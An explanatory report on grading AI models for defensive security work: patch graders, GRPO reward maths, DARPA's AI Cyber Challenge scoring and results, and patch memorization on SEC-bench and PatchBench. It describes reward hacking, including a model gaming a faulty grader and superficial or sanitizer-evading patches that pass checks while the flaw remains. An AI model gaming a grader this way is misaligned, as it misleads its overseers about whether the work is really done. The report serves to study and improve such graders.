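# Reward environments for defensive cybersecurity skills such as patching and secure coding

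## Why defensive work is hard to grade

A reward environment consists of a task, a workspace in which a model acts, and a grader that scores the result for training. AI developers use these environments to teach large language models to write and repair software. Some environments train offensive security skills, where the model finds and exploits a flaw in a program. Others train defensive skills, where the model removes a flaw from an existing program (patching) or writes a new program without flaws (secure coding). A grader can often settle an offensive task by running the program once, but it can rarely settle a defensive task that way. This difference matters because training reinforces whatever the grader accepts.

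### A flaw, an exploit and a patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its owners never intended, such as reveal a password. An exploit is an input, or a small program, that takes advantage of the flaw. A patch is a change to the code that removes it. The following function in the language C is a shortened version of an example in MITRE's *CWE-125*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses:

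```c
int get_value(int *array, int len, int index) {
    return array[index];
}
```

The function returns one number from a list. If the list holds ten numbers, the valid positions run from 0 to 9. C does not check positions automatically, so a call with index 10 returns whatever is in memory just past the end of the list, which is called an out-of-bounds read. According to MITRE, an attacker who can choose the index may obtain cryptographic keys, obtain memory addresses that make a further attack more reliable, or crash the program. The Heartbleed bug was an out-of-bounds read in which the software used an inconsistent length value without checking it and returned memory that could include private keys.

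The call with index 10 is a proof of vulnerability, meaning an input that triggers the flaw (many papers call it a proof of concept). A developer who had only that input to go on might replace the body of the function with this:

```c
    if (index < len) return array[index];
    return -1;
```

The new check rejects index 10 and everything above it. But C also accepts negative indexes, and index −1 reads the memory just before the list. MITRE gives this incomplete check as its example of vulnerable code. The correct condition is `index >= 0 && index < len`.

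An illegal read often has no visible effect, because the program returns a meaningless number and carries on. Developers therefore compile the program with a sanitizer, which adds checks that stop the program and print a report when it misuses memory or does something undefined. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*, a sanitizer for C and C++ programs, detects accesses outside a block of memory, use of memory the program has already given back, and several related errors. It halts the program at the first error, prints the offending line and the chain of function calls that led there, and ends with an exit code that a grader can read. These checks typically double the program's running time. According to LLVM's documentation, the tool produces no false alarms. However, it detects errors only on inputs that somebody runs, and as MITRE notes, it reports the error condition rather than the original mistake.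 In a large program, the bad index may come from a calculation many functions away from the reported line.

The inputs come from a fuzzer, which runs a program on many generated inputs and keeps the ones that crash it. A fuzzer can also start from an input already known to crash the program. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) let a fuzzer alter each original crashing input for up to twelve hours. They kept the altered versions that still crashed the program, because these tend to reach the same flaw by different routes. For the function above, a fuzzer that started with 10 would probably try −1 before long.

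Neither tool tests whether the program still does its job. Developers check this with regression tests, which come from the project's existing suite and show whether a change broke something that worked. For example, a test might confirm that position 3 of a known list still returns the fourth number. A patch that makes the function return −1 in every case would pass any amount of fuzzing but fail this test.

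### One input against all inputs

A single input that makes a program misbehave is enough to show that the program has a flaw. A grader for flaw-finding therefore runs the model's input under a sanitizer and reads the exit code, without evaluating the rest of the program. Because the sanitizer raises no false alarms, an accepted answer is almost certainly right.

A patch is correct, or a new program free of flaws, only if it works properly for every possible input. One bad input disproves that claim, but successful tests prove it only if they cover every case. Testing every case is impractical even for `get_value`. It takes two numbers, `len` and `index`, which each have about 4.3 billion possible values on an ordinary computer, giving roughly 18 quintillion pairs. Trying them all at a billion calls per second would take more than five centuries. Real programs have far more possible inputs,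 because they read whole files and network messages.

A reader can still see that the condition `index >= 0 && index < len` is enough, because reasoning covers all the numbers at once. A proof checker, a program that verifies mathematical arguments step by step, can check such reasoning automatically. It verifies that the code meets a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do. If the specification for `get_value` is "never read outside the list", the version that always returns −1 meets it. A better specification adds that the function must return the number at `index` whenever that position exists. Even then, the proof assumes that `len` is the true length of the list. If a caller passes a `len` of 20 for a list of ten numbers, the correct check accepts index 15 and the function reads outside the list.

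*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of grader errors, points out that the proof checker Lean certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement captures the intended problem. The review cites an audit that reported 4,833 defects in five collections of formal problems, 398 of which the auditors confirmed by mechanical proof. The defects included vacuous statements, which inflate scores, and unprovable ones, which deflate them.

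### What a defensive grader has to confirm

To reward only correct patches, a grader has to confirm that each patch removes the cause of the flaw on every path through the program, leaves intended behaviour unchanged, and adds no new flaw.

The usual check for the flaw itself is to rerun the proof of vulnerability. The half-finished patch passes because index 10 now returns −1. Adding variants from a fuzzer makes the check stronger, and they would probably include index −1. But in a program with many functions, the same bad value may reach the same memory through a caller that no variant exercises.

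The grader checks intended behaviour with the regression tests, which cover only what the developers thought to test. For example, the condition `index > 0 && index < len` is safe but makes the first number in the list unreachable, and a suite with no test for position 0 would not catch this. Tests of the old program also cannot establish what the function should do with a bad index. Returning −1 is a poor choice if the list may contain −1, because the caller cannot tell an error from a value. The right behaviour depends on what the project's developers want, which the code may not record.

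MITRE's example shows how a patch can contain a correct check and still leave or introduce a flaw. In the full version, a bad index leads to an error branch that prints a message containing `array[index]`, the element that the check has just found to be out of bounds. MITRE's correction changes only the condition, so the corrected function would still make the illegal read in its error handling. A sanitizer would catch this mistake as soon as anyone ran the function with a bad index. But if a patch added a flaw that only a quite different input could trigger, a grader whose inputs were all derived from the original crash would miss it.

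Wang and colleagues write that patches are commonly checked by replaying the crashing input, running the developers' test suite, and replaying fuzzed variants of the input. A patch can pass all three checks while the flaw stays reachable by another path, so a patch that passes is called plausible and may not be correct. When they compared their own repair system, Kumushi, with OpenAI's coding agent Codex on 178 flaws in C and C++ programs, the three checks did not distinguish between the two systems, but human experts preferred Kumushi's patches more often. Both systems produced a plausible patch for 144 of the flaws, and the experts preferred Kumushi's patch for 68 of these, preferred Codex's for 39, and judged the two equal for 37. This result calls for some caution because Kumushi's developers ran the comparison, although the experts reviewed the patches blind.

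Patches written by a project's own developers can be an unreliable standard for grading. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which a significant fraction of these patches treated a symptom and left the underlying defect in place. A grader must know the cause of a defect to judge whether a patch removes it, and finding the cause automatically remains an open research problem. Some training work doesn't run the patches at all. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) found that vulnerability repair often lacks rewards based on execution.

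### How a model learns from a score

Reinforcement learning improves a model by letting it act, scoring the result, and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. When an automatic check supplies the score, researchers speak of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A common algorithm for it is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. The older method, proximal policy optimization, needs a second model of similar size to estimate how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO does without the second model and compares each attempt with others at the same task. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, set out one round in four steps:

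1. The model makes several independent attempts at one task.
2. The grader scores each attempt, in the simplest case with 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected.
3. The training program works out an advantage for each attempt by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread.
4. It adjusts the model so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and attempts with a negative advantage become less likely.

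In symbols, with r for the score of one attempt:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

The practical versions limit how much the model can change in one round, but the learning signal still comes from the same source. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the model as becoming more like the answers "marked as correct". The algorithm learns only from that marking.

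Suppose eight attempts at a patching task produce two correct patches and six wrong ones. The grader accepts both correct patches and three of the wrong ones, which stop the original input from causing a crash but leave the flaw reachable by other routes. Five of the eight attempts therefore score 1, so the average is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. The table compares the resulting advantages with those a perfect grader would produce.

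| Attempts | Advantage with this grader | Advantage with a perfect grader |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 correct patches, accepted | +0.77 | +1.73 |
| 3 wrong patches, accepted | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| 3 wrong patches, rejected | −1.29 | −0.58 |

Training reinforces each wrong patch that passed exactly as much as each correct one. Three wrong patches and two correct ones passed, so 60% of the reinforcement goes to wrong work. The correct patches also lose more than half of the advantage they should have had, because the wrong patches scored just as high. In DeepSeekMath's version with a single final score, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt receives the same advantage, so the reasoning that led to a superficial fix is reinforced along with the fix.

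If the grader accepts all eight attempts, the average is 1, every score minus the average is 0, and the model learns nothing from the task. The same holds when all eight fail. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards such groups and draws more tasks until the batch contains only groups with mixed results. This saves computation, but the filter relies on the same scores. If a superficial patch is easy to write and always passes, the system drops the task as solved, and the model gets no training signal toward the deeper fix.

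### How many rewards go to correct work

The outcome in the eight-attempt example depends on three quantities. Let p be the base rate, the share of all attempts that are correct. Let a be the false-accept rate, the share of wrong attempts that the grader scores as right, and let b be the false-reject rate, the share of correct attempts that it scores as wrong. Then

share of rewarded attempts that are correct = p(1 − b) / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a]

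The numerator counts the correct attempts that pass, and the denominator counts all attempts that pass, correct or wrong. In the example, p is 0.25, a is 0.5 and b is 0, which gives 0.4, so two in five passing attempts are correct.

A grader that is right 90% of the time can still give half its rewards to wrong patches when most attempts are wrong. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at fixing a hard set of flaws, and 100 are correct. If the grader misjudges 10% of the correct attempts and 10% of the wrong ones, it accepts 90 of the 100 correct patches and 90 of the 900 wrong ones.

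| Correct attempts (p) | False-accept rate (a) | False-reject rate (b) | Rewarded attempts that are correct |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 10% | 10% | 8% |
| 10% | 10% | 0% | 53% |
| 10% | 1% | 10% | 91% |

The same grader produces less reliable rewards as tasks get harder. When correct attempts are rare, eliminating false rejects barely helps, while cutting false accepts from 10% to 1% can raise the share of rewards that go to correct attempts from 50% to 91%. This is a problem for defensive work because tests tend to err by accepting wrong patches. Gupta and Joshi tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues with tests. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated attacker that could retry found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. This isn't the false-accept rate for ordinary attempts, since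 the attacker was trying to fool the tests, but it shows that many tasks have tests that a wrong patch can pass.

A model can still learn when a large share of its rewards are wrong, because the grader also rejects wrong attempts, and those rejections discourage wrong answers. In the eight-attempt example, the six wrong patches have an average advantage of −0.26, against +0.77 for the correct ones. Rad and colleagues define J, known as Youden's index, as 1 − a − b, and show that the average gap between correct and wrong attempts equals J divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Their model of the process predicts that wrong answers die out as long as J is above zero, and that errors only slow this down. At zero the trained model drifts, and below zero it gets worse. The 10%-and-10% grader has a J of 0.8 at every base rate in the table. In their experiments with a small model on Python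 programming tasks, the direction of learning changed at J = 0, as predicted. The kind of error also mattered. By Gupta and Joshi's account, at J = 0.3 the model scored 16.0 when false rejects dominated and 14.6 when false accepts did, against 20.8 with clean scores.

The prediction assumes that the grader errs at random, so that no kind of wrong attempt is more likely to pass than another. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when some kinds are. They trained small models on sums with decimal numbers, where the true answer is always available, and built specific faults into the grader. In one run the grader accepted any output that contained the word "python". The model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result, and ended at 0.6% correct, compared with 85.6% under a clean grader, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary.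 In another run the grader accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. After about 50 steps nearly every wrong answer passed, almost all groups had uniform scores, and progress stalled below the level of clean training. The outcome depended on how much reward the fault offered and how often the model already produced the output that triggered it. The false-accept rate at the start of a run did not predict the outcome.

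Superficial patches seem likely to score high on both. A check at the line the sanitizer reports will stop the known crash, and Wang and colleagues observe that repair agents drift towards such edits without being trained to. The near-miss sums seem closer to patching, since a half-finished check is partly right. If that is right, the expected failure is a plateau of plausible patches rather than a collapse. Weak tests do not always cause even this failure. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of simple programming tasks in which leaky tests raised the training score by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on separate tasks by only 0.20. The number of false accepts did not grow over 800 steps.

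A developer who knows a grader's error rates can partly correct for its errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) replaces each score r with (r − a) / (1 − a − b), where a is the share of wrong attempts the grader accepts and b is the share of correct attempts it rejects. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, an acceptance counts for about 1.29 and a rejection for about −0.14, so wrong attempts average 0 and correct ones average 1. When the researchers injected random errors at exactly those rates into the grading of mathematics problems, the method restored most of the lost performance. Gupta and Joshi found no test of it against errors that a model can learn to trigger. The method also requires an estimate of a, and to measure that for patches, someone has to review a sample of plausible ones and decide which are correct.

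## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and its scoring of patches

The AI Cyber Challenge was a competition from 2023 to 2025 to build systems that find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran it with ARPA-H, a government agency for health research. The organizers published their formula for scoring patches and later gave researchers access to the results, so the contest is a detailed example of how a patch grader can work and where it goes wrong.

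### The final round

Seven of the 42 teams that entered reached the final. Each had built a cyber reasoning system, a program that directs fuzzers, other analysis tools and commercial language models. The scored round opened on 26 June 2025, and the systems ran unattended for about 143 hours, according to *SoK*, a systematic review of the final (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026). Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Members of three finalist teams and of Kudu Dynamics, the company that organized the contest, helped write the review.

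The organizers set 48 scored challenges based on 24 open-source projects, 14 in C and 10 in Java. The projects ranged in size from libexif, a library of 16,000 lines, to the network analyser Wireshark, with 4.9 million. The challenges contained 63 scored flaws, 40 in C and 23 in Java. The organizers wrote most of them into the code by hand, using old flaws as patterns, because language models may have memorized published flaws and their fixes. A few were real flaws that turned up while the organizers prepared the challenges.

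A system had to search a whole project in 16 challenges and find flaws that a particular code change had introduced in the other 32. The winning team's report, *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), gives the time limits as 12 hours for a whole project and six hours for a change.

Every scored challenge came with at least one harness, a small program that passes an input to part of the project. Under the rules, a flaw counted only if some input to a harness could make the program crash or, in some cases, hang. This requirement let the organizers check discoveries automatically, but it excluded flaws that don't have these effects.

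### How the points worked

Before the final, DARPA (2025) announced that patching a flaw would carry three times the weight of finding one. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) sets out the formulas for four kinds of submission, where t is a factor for speed:

| Submission | Points when correct |
|---|---|
| Patch | 6 × t |
| Proof of vulnerability | 2 × t |
| Verdict on a static-analysis report | 1 × t |
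| Bundle, which links findings about the same flaw | Half the combined points of the proof and patch if it contains both, plus 1 to 3 if it links a report |

A static analyser checks code for flaws without running it. The organizers sent the systems 13 reports, five of them false, in the format these tools use, and each system could assess whether a report was correct.

The speed factor starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0.5 at the deadline:

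t = 0.5 + time remaining / (2 × length of the challenge)

A correct patch earned between 3 and 6 points, a proof between 1 and 2, and a verdict between 0.5 and 1. A correct bundle earned up to 7 points, and an incorrect one subtracted its value. Zhang and colleagues give the range for bundles as −7 to +7, but on a literal reading of the guide, the largest loss was 4 points, because the bonus for linking a report fell to zero when any link was wrong. The organizers based the weights on how much developer time correct submissions save and incorrect ones waste.

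The organizers then multiplied the total for each challenge by an accuracy multiplier:

challenge score = [1 − (1 − r)^4] × (proofs + patches + verdicts + bundles)

Here r is the share of the system's counted submissions on that challenge that were accurate. The system loses 0.01% of its points at an r of 0.9, 6.25% at 0.5, and 13% at 0.4. These values match the rounded figures in the review.

A proof that didn't reproduce the crash lowered r, as did a patch that failed to build or fixed no known flaw. So did a patch that the organizers passed over in favour of another from the same system. But a patch that built and then failed the project's functional tests had no effect on r. According to the guide, this was because developers normally revise a patch after a failed test, and because a system might not have been able to run the tests itself.

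### Testing a patch against every team's proofs

The semifinal, in August 2024, used a weaker check. The organizers scored each patch against an individual proof of a flaw, so a patch could score by blocking one input. A system also had to prove a flaw itself before its patch counted, which put systems that were good at patching but poor at finding flaws at a disadvantage.

For the final, the organizers dropped the requirement. After each deadline, they grouped all the teams' proofs and their own by underlying flaw. A patch counted as fixing a flaw only if it stopped every proof in that flaw's group. *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025), by Trail of Bits, the security company that later came second, explains the rule as an incentive to fix the root cause instead of filtering out a particular input.

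Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) points out that the rule also let one team's proofs get past another team's patch and reduce that team's accuracy. Extra working proofs of the same flaw did not affect r, but only the last one submitted scored, so a team that added proofs later lost some of its points for speed.

The strength of the pooled check depends on how many different proofs there are for a flaw. DARPA's guide gives an example in which one flaw has five proofs, from three teams and the organizers, while another has a single proof from one team. A patch for the flaw with one proof is tested against no more inputs than it would have been in the semifinal. A training environment has no rival teams, so its developers would have to produce different proofs themselves, for example by fuzzing or by collecting them from many attempts at the same task.

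The new rule gave credit for some good patches that the old one would have ignored. The proxy program shadowsocks-libev had five memory overflows of the same kind in one large text-parsing function. Three systems patched some of these flaws without having a proof for them, and Zhang and colleagues found that some patches fixed every instance of the mistake at once.

Automatic checks could not rule out every fake fix, so the guide threatened disqualification for the rest. For example, a patch can prevent a double free, an error in which a program releases the same memory twice, by deleting every call that releases memory. The program then never releases any, and the guide rejected this as an unrealistic fix. It also banned patches that run the faulty code in a separate process so that the sanitizer misses the crash. The organizers reserved the right to audit submissions by hand after the round.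 A training environment would need an automatic check for each of these tricks, because a threat of disqualification does not affect a model that only receives a score.

### When a doubtful patch pays

A system that was unsure of a patch had to weigh the points it might gain against the damage to its accuracy. Let S be the points it already had on the challenge, before the multiplier, and let v be the value of the new patch. Let M be the multiplier, which has one value now, another if the patch succeeds and a third if it fails. Submitting pays on average when the chance of success is above

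p* = S × (M now − M after failure) / [(S + v) × M after success − S × M after failure]

A system that has submitted only one early proof has 2 points. Adding a correct patch straight away would raise its score to 8 points, while adding a wrong one would make half of its submissions wrong and lower its score to 1.875. The system risks losing 0.125 points to gain 6, so the patch is worth submitting if its chance of being correct is above 2%. The table gives the break-even chance in other situations. The 24 points in the last two rows come from two flaws, each with a proof, a patch and a bundle.

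| Position on the challenge | Break-even chance, patch worth 6 | Break-even chance, patch worth 3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| No points yet | any chance | any chance |
| 2 points from 1 accurate submission, no errors | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 points from 1 accurate submission, 1 error | 4.3% | 8.1% |
| 24 points from 6 accurate submissions, no errors | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 24 points from 6 accurate submissions, 6 errors | 7.8% | 13.6% |

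A system with no points loses nothing immediately by submitting a wrong patch, but the error would reduce any points it later earns on that challenge. In every row, a patch is worth submitting even if it is probably wrong.

Linking a doubtful patch to a proof is riskier. If the patch is correct, the bundle adds as many as 4 points. If the patch fails, it scores zero, and the bundle subtracts half the proof's value, a loss of at most 1 point. Ignoring the multiplier, bundling raises the expected score when the patch has more than a 20% chance of being correct.

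The speed factor left time for careful checking. In a six-hour challenge, a patch lost half a point per hour, so five more minutes of fuzzing lowered its score by about 0.04 points. A full hour of testing would raise the expected score if it increased the chance of a correct patch from 80% to more than 87%.

### What a model would learn from this score

The contest did not train a model on its score, but the formulas show what such training would encourage. Suppose eight attempts at one challenge are scored with these formulas and compared using GRPO, the algorithm from the previous section that rates each attempt against its group. All eight find the same proof early and have 2 points. Three stop there, four add a wrong patch and end with 1.875 points, and one adds a correct patch and ends with 8.

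The correct attempt gets an advantage of +2.64. Each wrong patch gets −0.40, only slightly below the −0.34 for each attempt that stopped without submitting one. The five attempts that submitted a patch average +0.21, so training makes submitting more likely.

The result changes if the model never succeeds. Suppose four attempts add a wrong patch and four stop without adding one. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so the 0.125-point penalty becomes an advantage of −1 for each wrong patch and +1 for each attempt that stopped. The model would learn to stop on tasks where none of its attempts work, and to risk a wrong patch on tasks where one sometimes does.

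The score would also encourage a model to split its fixes. A patch earned at most 6 points no matter how many flaws it repaired, and the organizers gave priority to patches that were specific when choosing which to score. On a plain reading of these rules, one patch for all five overflows in shadowsocks-libev would earn up to 6 points, while five patches for one overflow each would earn up to 30. A project's developers might well prefer the single patch.

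Another problem would arise if a model lost only time by retrying after failed functional tests. It could revise a patch until the tests passed, but the automatic score would not train it to preserve behaviour that the tests do not cover.

### Results

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. In the semifinal, the competing systems had found 22 of 59 flaws and patched 15.

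Other sources give lower percentages for the same result because they use an earlier count of the planted flaws. Andrew Carney, who managed the programme, put the count at 70 in his award presentation (Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*), which gave 77% found and 61% patched. DARPA later corrected the total to 63, which raised the shares to 86% and 68%. Some papers, including Kim and colleagues' report, still use 70. The 68% is a share of all 63 flaws, although DARPA's corrected page describes it as a share of those the teams identified. The teams patched 80% of the 54 flaws they found.

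The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 and reported patches for 11. Carney's slides show that all 11 patches were for Java code and that the teams patched none of the six flaws in C. Zhang and colleagues, using the competition database, count 25 real flaws in ten projects, with patches for 12.

The next table combines the final scores with the review's figures for patches. The last column shows how many points each team lost because of the accuracy multiplier.

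| Team | Final score | Patches counted | Patch accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 37 | 83.8% | 0.4 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 24 | 79.2% | 0.6 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 63 | 31.7% | 16.3 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 60 | 23.3% | 13.5 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 11 | 100% | 0.1 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 4 | 75.0% | 0.3 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 3 | 33.3% | 1.1 |

Theori's result shows that the penalty was light but could still affect the ranking. About 20 of its 63 patches were right, and it lost 16.3 points in all for its many errors, less than the value of three patches submitted promptly. But without the multiplier, Theori would have finished about 7 points ahead of Trail of Bits instead of 8.7 points behind. Soon after the final, before DARPA had released the data, Trail of Bits (2025) suggested that accuracy had helped it to second place, and the review's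 analysis supports this.

Patch accuracy in the competition reflects a team's strategy as well as the quality of its patches. Theori and Fuzzing Brain made most of their errors in bursts on one or two challenges. The reviewers think this probably happened because the teams' systems generated patches in parallel and did too little to remove duplicates.

The bundle results are separate evidence that patches were the weak point. The teams submitted 99 bundles, and 91 were correct. Seven of the other eight failed because their patches failed, and one linked findings that did not belong together.

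### How the teams checked their own patches

Before submitting a patch, every system rebuilt the program and replayed at least one proof, and all but 42-b3yond-6ug also ran the project's tests. Most replayed several proofs. Trail of Bits used up to 15 for each sanitizer and Shellphish up to 20 for each flaw, while Lacrosse used only one. Team Atlanta's system used one proof while revising a patch, to keep each cycle short, then ran the finished patch against all its proofs.

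Two teams fuzzed the patched program to look for inputs that still crashed it. Shellphish did this for five minutes, and Fuzzing Brain did it for 25 seconds, but only for patches that Fuzzing Brain had written without a proof. Three teams also had a language model judge whether a patch fixed the cause of the flaw.

Theori, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse submitted some patches for suspected flaws that they could not prove, but delayed these patches to limit penalties. Theori waited at least 45 minutes, Fuzzing Brain waited until half the time had passed, and Lacrosse waited until 30 minutes before the deadline.

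According to Zhang and colleagues, the more accurate systems all used several proofs, fuzzing after the patch, or a language model's criticism of its own work. This is weak evidence that the checks caused the accuracy, because the less accurate systems used them too. Theori tested its patches against all its proofs, and Fuzzing Brain used several proofs and, for its unproven patches, a short fuzzing run and a language-model judge. Zhang and colleagues also did not test the systems with one check removed at a time. Shellphish's perfect record covers only 11 patches, and a system that is right 80% of the time would get all 11 right about one time in twelve.

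### Accepted patches that were wrong

To find out how hard the flaws were, the reviewers ran two reference agents on all 63. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, a simple agent from Team Atlanta's system that searches the code, writes a patch and tries again if it fails. Both received a working proof, the sanitizer's report and the chain of function calls that led to the crash, and each made three runs per flaw. Automatic checks then built the program, replayed the proof and ran the functional tests, and two experts read the patches that passed.

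The experts rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 accepted patches (37.7%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (45.6%). MultiRetrieval ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and the version of Claude Code was from August 2025, so current models may have lower error rates.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the false-accept rate. The 33 and 31 patches that survived match the number of flaws that the reviewers list as solved by each agent, so the counts appear to be per flaw. In that case Claude Code failed to fix 30 of the 63 flaws, and the automatic checks accepted a wrong patch for 20 of those, or 67%. For MultiRetrieval the figure is 26 of 32, or 81%. The rate for a single attempt is probably lower, since several tries give a wrong patch more chances to pass. If the checks rejected no correct patches, Youden's index would be about 0.33 for Claude Code and 0.19 for MultiRetrieval. Both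 values are above zero, so training on such checks should still help if the errors were random, but the experts found that the errors followed patterns:

- Some patches treated a symptom and left the cause. Several flaws made a program loop forever, and the agents often added a fixed limit on the number of rounds without correcting the faulty logic.
- Some fixes were incomplete. When a faulty memory function left a pointer to memory that the program had already given back, the agents patched the place that called the function and left the function itself unchanged.
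- Some patches changed what the program was meant to do. In the image library libavif, a patch stopped the crash but produced wrong colours along edges, because the colour conversion depends on neighbouring pixels that the patch mishandled.
- Some patches added a new flaw. In systemd, a collection of basic programs for Linux, an agent removed a call that releases memory, so the program leaked memory instead.
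- Some patches showed a lack of specialist knowledge. In Wireshark, agents confused the length that a network packet claims to have with the length that the program had verified.

Adding more proofs to the grader should expose an incomplete fix, provided that one of them reaches the flaw by another route. More proofs would not catch wrong colours, which need a test of the picture. A limit on the number of loop iterations is even harder to catch, because it stops the program from hanging on every input that triggers the flaw. A grader would need a legitimate input that takes more iterations than the patch allows, or a reader who understands why the loop fails to end.

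The contest systems correctly patched 16 flaws that neither reference agent could fix, including the flaw in the memory function. The review puts the error rate of the more accurate systems at 16–21%, based on the patch accuracy of Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits. This isn't directly comparable with the reference agents' 38–46%, because the teams' figure covers all counted patches, including any that failed to build or that the organizers passed over, while the agents' figure covers only patches that had passed the automatic checks.

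Later research on the same flaws has sometimes used a weaker grader than the final did. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of patching agent on 19 of the Java flaws. It counted a patch as correct if it stopped the supplied proof and passed the functional tests. Claude Code fixed 16 of the 19 by this standard, or 84%. In the review, Claude Code's patches also passed the automatic checks for 84% of the flaws, but only 52% of the flaws had a patch that the experts accepted after reading it. The two studies used different sets of flaws, so the match may be a coincidence. Even so, Xu and colleagues' 84% is best read as a rate of plausible patches.

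All the contest systems and both reference agents failed to patch the same seven Java flaws, four of which were infinite loops. The patching agents relied heavily on the report of where a program crashed, and a program that hangs provides little of that information.

### What decided the ranking

The final scores are a poor measure of how well each system could patch. Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability accounts for most of the gap between the teams' scores. Team Atlanta, the winner, recalls that the lengthy run required "extreme engineering reliability". Its system kept working through all seven phases of the final and scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up.

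Other systems lost points for reasons that had little to do with security. The Wireshark challenge in the third phase needed about a terabyte of disk space, and the reviewers suspect that this disabled the systems from Trail of Bits and Theori, which stopped gaining points around that time. Lacrosse's main scheduling computer ran out of memory, and from then on the system produced nothing but proofs of a single flaw, more than 1,200 of them. The system from 42-b3yond-6ug found 41 flaws, two fewer than Team Atlanta's, but lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission code. Team Atlanta's system failed without warning on every challenge from the Java project poi.

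The reviewers estimate that a system that reliably ran plain fuzzing and a simple patching agent could have finished in the top three. A low score may therefore mean that a system patched badly, that it broke down or that its team chose a poor strategy, and the reviewers cannot use the logs to separate these causes.

The contest also differed from a training run because the score never changed the models. Only the engineers could learn from it, and they had three unscored practice rounds to adapt their systems to the rules. Team Atlanta did train one model in advance, but for the narrower job of retrieving the code that a patching agent needs. Kim and colleagues describe training it with GRPO.

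Training a model on the whole contest would be expensive. The seven teams spent a combined $359,000 in the final, according to Carney. At that rate, a single pass through the tasks, with eight attempts at each challenge, would cost about $410,000. Patching alone costs far less when the environment supplies the proofs. The reviewers spent $119.53 in model fees to run Claude Code on all 63 flaws, but they needed a person-week of expert work to determine which of the accepted patches were correct.

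## PatchBench and the gap between stopping a crash and fixing a flaw

PatchBench is a set of 213 patching tasks whose grader automates part of this expert reading. It runs the patched program and a correctly repaired copy on the same inputs and compares what they do. Researchers at the University of Maryland built it in 2026 because leading models scored close to the maximum on an older benchmark, SEC-bench, and the researchers doubted that those scores reflected good patches.

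### Near-perfect scores on SEC-bench

*SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used language-model agents to turn public reports of C and C++ flaws into patching tasks, at $0.87 per verified task. Each task supplies the code, a description of the flaw and a working proof of vulnerability. The grader applies the model's patch, compiles the program and replays the proof. The patch passes if the sanitizer no longer reports the flaw. The grader does not run the project's own tests.

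On SEC-bench's original 200 tasks, the best agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded 34.0% of the time. The benchmark has since grown to 300 tasks. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passes 97.3% of them on a budget of at most $5 per task.

They had two doubts about this result. One was that the flaws and their fixes are public, so a model may have memorized the developers' patch during training. To estimate how often this happens, they scored the similarity between each generated patch and the developers' patch from 0 to 1:

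similarity = 0.3 × matching tokens + 0.3 × matching tokens, with keywords weighted more + 0.2 × matching code structure + 0.2 × matching data flow

The score ignores comments and treats added and removed lines separately. Shen and colleagues counted a patch as memorized if it scored above 0.75, a threshold they chose to match the judgements of three security researchers.

| Model | Patches above 0.75, model shown only the vulnerable code | Patches above 0.75, agent with the whole project |
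|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (agent: Codex) | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (agent: Claude Code) | 10.7% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (agent: OpenHands) | 13.0% | 24.3% |

The average is 11% for the models alone and 25% for the agents. Shen and colleagues suspect that the extra context helps a model recall the old patch. But an agent that can explore the project and test its work may also arrive at the developers' fix independently, especially if the fix is a single bounds check. The security researchers judged only whether patches were alike, which doesn't show whether an agent recalled the fix or worked it out. Lee and colleagues earlier compared two older models on 15 flaws from before each model's training cutoff and 15 from after it. They found no significant difference, but a test this small could easily miss a moderate effect. An unknown share of the 25% therefore comes from memory.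 Rewarding those patches in training would reinforce recall, which doesn't help with a newly discovered flaw.

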